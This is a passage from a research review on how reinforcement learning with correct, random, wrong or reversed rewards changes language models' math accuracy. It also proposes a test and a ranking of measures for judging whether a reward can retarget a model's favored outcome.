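| Nothing in particular (half of all responses, at random) | +21.4 | 82% |
| Any answer in the required box | +13.8 | 93% |

Whether training appears to respond to the reward depends on which outcome researchers measure. Judged by accuracy, it seems to respond little, since even random and wrong rewards produced most of the gain. But the Python column shows that the correct reward made code less common than before training, while all the others made it more common.

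Shao and colleagues think the Python habit explains part of the puzzle. The model couldn't run its code, but before training its answers were correct 60.9 percent of the time when they contained code and 28.0 percent when they didn't. Anything that made code more common could therefore raise accuracy. Forcing the untrained model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15 points. A follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that using meaningless placeholder text as a prompt raised it by 19.4 points.

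The effect depended heavily on the model family. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B also gained from the wrong-answer reward, but the Llama and OLMo2 models mostly stayed flat or got worse under random and wrong rewards. OLMo2-7B never wrote code on the test. Its SFT version wrote code in 98 percent of answers but was right less often with code (21 percent) than without it (40 percent), so amplifying the habit of writing code would make such a model less accurate.

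The results also depended on the test. On the 2025 AIME, whose problems are newer than any of the models' training data, the correct reward had a clear advantage. The other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

None of the rewards in the table is a permutation of the correct one. A random reward favors no outcome, so it resembles a tie and shows what the prior and the algorithm produce on their own. The wrong-answer reward does favor particular answers, but Shao and colleagues suspect that many of these are close to correct and come from largely sound reasoning. Accuracy on a separate test also can't show whether the model learned to give the rewarded wrong answers on the training problems.

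Their experiments with code come closer to the definition. When they rewarded only answers containing the word "python", over 99 percent of the model's answers contained code within 20 steps. In other runs, they rewarded an answer only if it avoided the word and met one of the usual conditions. Rewarding correct answers without Python still raised accuracy, but rewarding boxed answers without Python no longer did. A permuted pair would reward Python in one run and its absence in the other, with no further condition, and then count how often Python appears after each run. The run rewarding its absence would be more informative, because the prior already favored code.

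### Contamination, clipping and the strength of the model

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute the gains from spurious rewards mainly to contamination, meaning that test problems had been in the pretraining data. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6 percent of the problems and answered 53.6 percent correctly. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. On a newer benchmark, the Qwen model reproduced the rest of none of the problems and answered 2 percent correctly. If the model has memorized the answers, almost any training that gets it to write in its usual style could lead it to produce them.

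Part of the apparent gain may also come from format. The pretrained Qwen models did much worse with the official chat template than without it, and Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's improvement only brought it up to its original score without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly question the baselines in *Spurious Rewards* and other RL papers. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model prompted with a few worked examples.

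In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping. Random rewards push the policy equally often in each direction, so without clipping their average effect is zero. The clipping rule treats likely and unlikely tokens differently, which can leave a net push toward what the model already prefers. In their original experiments, the run with clipping improved, while runs that removed clipping in three different ways did not reproduce the improvement within 650 steps. But when the runs without clipping were repeated with other seeds, the results were erratic and included some improvements.

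*Exploration vs Exploitation* disputes this explanation. In its random-reward runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had no KL penalty, clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of tokens, and accuracy often rose without clipping. The researchers estimate that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That ratio doesn't rule out an effect from clipping, because if the correction always pushed the same way while the rest averaged out, it would catch up with the accumulated noise after about 300 updates. The improvements without clipping are stronger evidence, because they show that accuracy can rise without it.

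*Exploration vs Exploitation* also reports that a distilled Llama model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6 to 76.6 percent within 100 steps of training without clipping, before training became unstable. The paper proposes that strong models benefit more because random rewards misdirect less of their training. If *c* of *G* responses are correct, the expected loss of useful advantage is *c*(*G* − *c*)/*G*. For 16 responses, this is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. However, this loss equals the whole advantage that a perfect reward would have given the correct responses, so the average push toward correct answers is zero at every level of accuracy. This calculation explains why training a strong policy is steadier, but not why the policy would improve on average.

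*Checking the Checkers* leaves open whether contamination, clipping or model strength explains the gain under an uninformative reward, since the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. In all three explanations, the gain comes from something the model had before RL, and that matters more for retargetability than which explanation is correct.

### Reversing the reward

Wu, Zhang and colleagues also reversed the reward, so that a wrong answer earned 1 and a correct one 0. To rule out memorized answers, they generated new arithmetic expressions with random numbers and operations. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily when trained on these problems with the correct reward. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and the reversed reward quickly eroded the model's ability.

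On this task, the reward clearly determined whether accuracy rose or fell. The experiment is weaker evidence that developers could have retargeted the model to an alternative of their choice. Each expression has one correct value and countless wrong ones, so almost any damage to the model would satisfy the reversed reward. A reward for one particular wrong answer, or for a different method, would be harder to satisfy by accident.

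The researchers also found that the token-level KL between the models before and after RL was much smaller on MATH-500 than on the new arithmetic problems. They take this as a sign that the model was recalling familiar text. Because the two sets contain different problems, the difference may partly reflect how predictable the text was. Still, the result is consistent with a small KL accompanying a large gain that depended little on the content of the reward.

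### Random rewards as a test of the starting model

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) use random rewards to study what further training can bring out of a model. They took checkpoints from successive stages of OLMo-2 7B's pretraining and trained them on synthetic arithmetic word problems. Early checkpoints barely improved even with the correct reward. Later ones improved with the correct reward but not with random ones. With checkpoints from mid-training, the stage when the developers switched to a curated mix of higher-quality data, some runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy.

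Accuracy before RL did not predict how a checkpoint would respond to it. Two checkpoints solved 3.5 percent of the problems beforehand, but their best runs with the correct reward reached 8.5 and 55 percent. Since the problems were synthetic, memorized test answers can't fully explain the gains.

To separate the effect of the model from that of the text it trains on, Mao and colleagues took one checkpoint from the end of ordinary pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. They saved responses from each, assigned random rewards, and trained both checkpoints on the same responses and rewards. Each row of the table summarizes 16 runs.

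| Source of responses | Model trained | Accuracy before | Best run | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretraining | 2.5% | 9.5% | +0.6 points |
| Pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | 80.0% | +4.5 |
| Mid-training | Pretraining | 2.5% | 14.0% | +2.9 |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 57.0% | +13.7 |

The later checkpoint gained more from either set of responses, so the quality of the sampled responses can't be the only factor. But the best runs exaggerate the difference. The run that reached 80 percent accounts for nearly all of the mean gain in its row, and the other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points on average.

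The prompt also mattered. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the problems with random tokens and trained a later checkpoint with random rewards. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent on real problems. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23 percent at any evaluation.

Mao and colleagues define a model's reachability as the highest expected performance that such training can attain within a fixed budget and set of training procedures. Reachability differs from retargetability because it concerns improvement on one task, not a switch between outcomes. Their results still bear on retargetability, because success depended on the correct reward for checkpoints from late pretraining but sometimes did not for those from mid-training. However, picking the best run by its test accuracy uses the correct answers,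 so the average over runs is a better guide to what random rewards do.

### A direct test

The following test is a proposal based on these results, not an established protocol. Developers would choose two outcomes, *A* and *B*, that a program can recognize and that aren't just the model breaking down. They would measure how often the starting checkpoint produces each, then train separate copies of it with a reward for *A*, a reward for *B* and a random reward. Each reward would need several seeds because runs with random rewards vary so much.

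*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a similar design, with four training runs that share their data, steps, seed and hardware and differ only in the reward. One run gets random rewards, and the researchers have committed in advance to withdrawing their result on any measure where it matches another run. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* also recommends uninformative rewards as a control.

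Suppose the starting model produces *B* 5 percent of the time and *A* otherwise. The table shows how often the trained models produce *B* in three hypothetical cases.

| Reward for *A* | Reward for *B* | Random reward | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 5% | The reward decides which outcome wins |
| 1% | 20% | 4% | The reward has an effect, but *A* wins either way |
| 85% | 90% | 88% | *B* wins whatever the reward |

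In the last case, comparing only the model rewarded for *B* with its reference would suggest that retargeting was highly successful, with a rise from 5 to 90 percent.

Repeating the test with smaller differences in reward would show how large a reward advantage *B* needs. If *B* loses even with a large advantage and no KL penalty, training on a few demonstrations of *B* before repeating RL could help identify the reason. If *B* then wins, that would suggest the first run sampled *B* too rarely. With a KL penalty, the result would be ambiguous, because the demonstrations also reduce the advantage *B* needs if the penalty is measured relative to the newly tuned model.

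The outcomes should be ones that matter at the end of a task. Turner and Tadepalli distinguish between retargeting an agent's next action and retargeting the final outcome, and they consider the former less useful and less worrying. Getting a model to begin with a different word changes an action, while getting an agent to complete a different plan changes the outcome and may require many different actions along the way.

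### Ranking the measures

The ranking in this table is also an inference from the calculations and experiments above. The table ranks the measures only by how useful they are for judging retargetability.

| Rank | Measure | Before training | After training with opposite rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Behavioral probe | Which outcome the starting model favors | Whether the favored outcome switched |
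| 2 | Pass@k for the alternative outcome | Whether training is likely to sample it | Whether each model could still produce the other's outcome |
| 3 | Sequence-level KL | The least distance that a switch would require | A limit on how much any outcome can differ |
| 4 | Next-token entropy and divergence | How varied the samples will be | Where in the text the two models diverge |
| 5 | Weight distance | Nothing | Whether the two updates point in opposite directions |

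Behavioral probes are the most relevant measure because retargetability is defined by which outcome the model favors, and a probe can measure that directly. To use this advantage, a study has to compare models trained under different rewards. Most probes of power-related choices have instead followed a single training pipeline from one stage to the next, so a lower score at the final stage doesn't show that a different reward would have raised it.

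Pass@k is the best predictor of retargetability before training, if the checker looks for the alternative outcome. A very low value strongly suggests that changing the reward will have no effect. A high value is less conclusive, because a KL penalty or stopping training early can still leave the original outcome more likely than the alternative.

KL between the two trained models is more useful than KL between one of them and the reference. A very small value means that the two rewards led to nearly the same behavior on that prompt, but a large value does not show whether the models differ in anything that matters.

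Token-level divergence and entropy can help explain a probe's result. An early rise in entropy, for example, is only a hint that the reward goes against the prior.

Weight distance is the least useful measure, because neither the size of an update nor its overlap with another shows which outcome it favors. Even if the two updates pointed in opposite directions, only a behavioral test could show that the favored outcome had switched.
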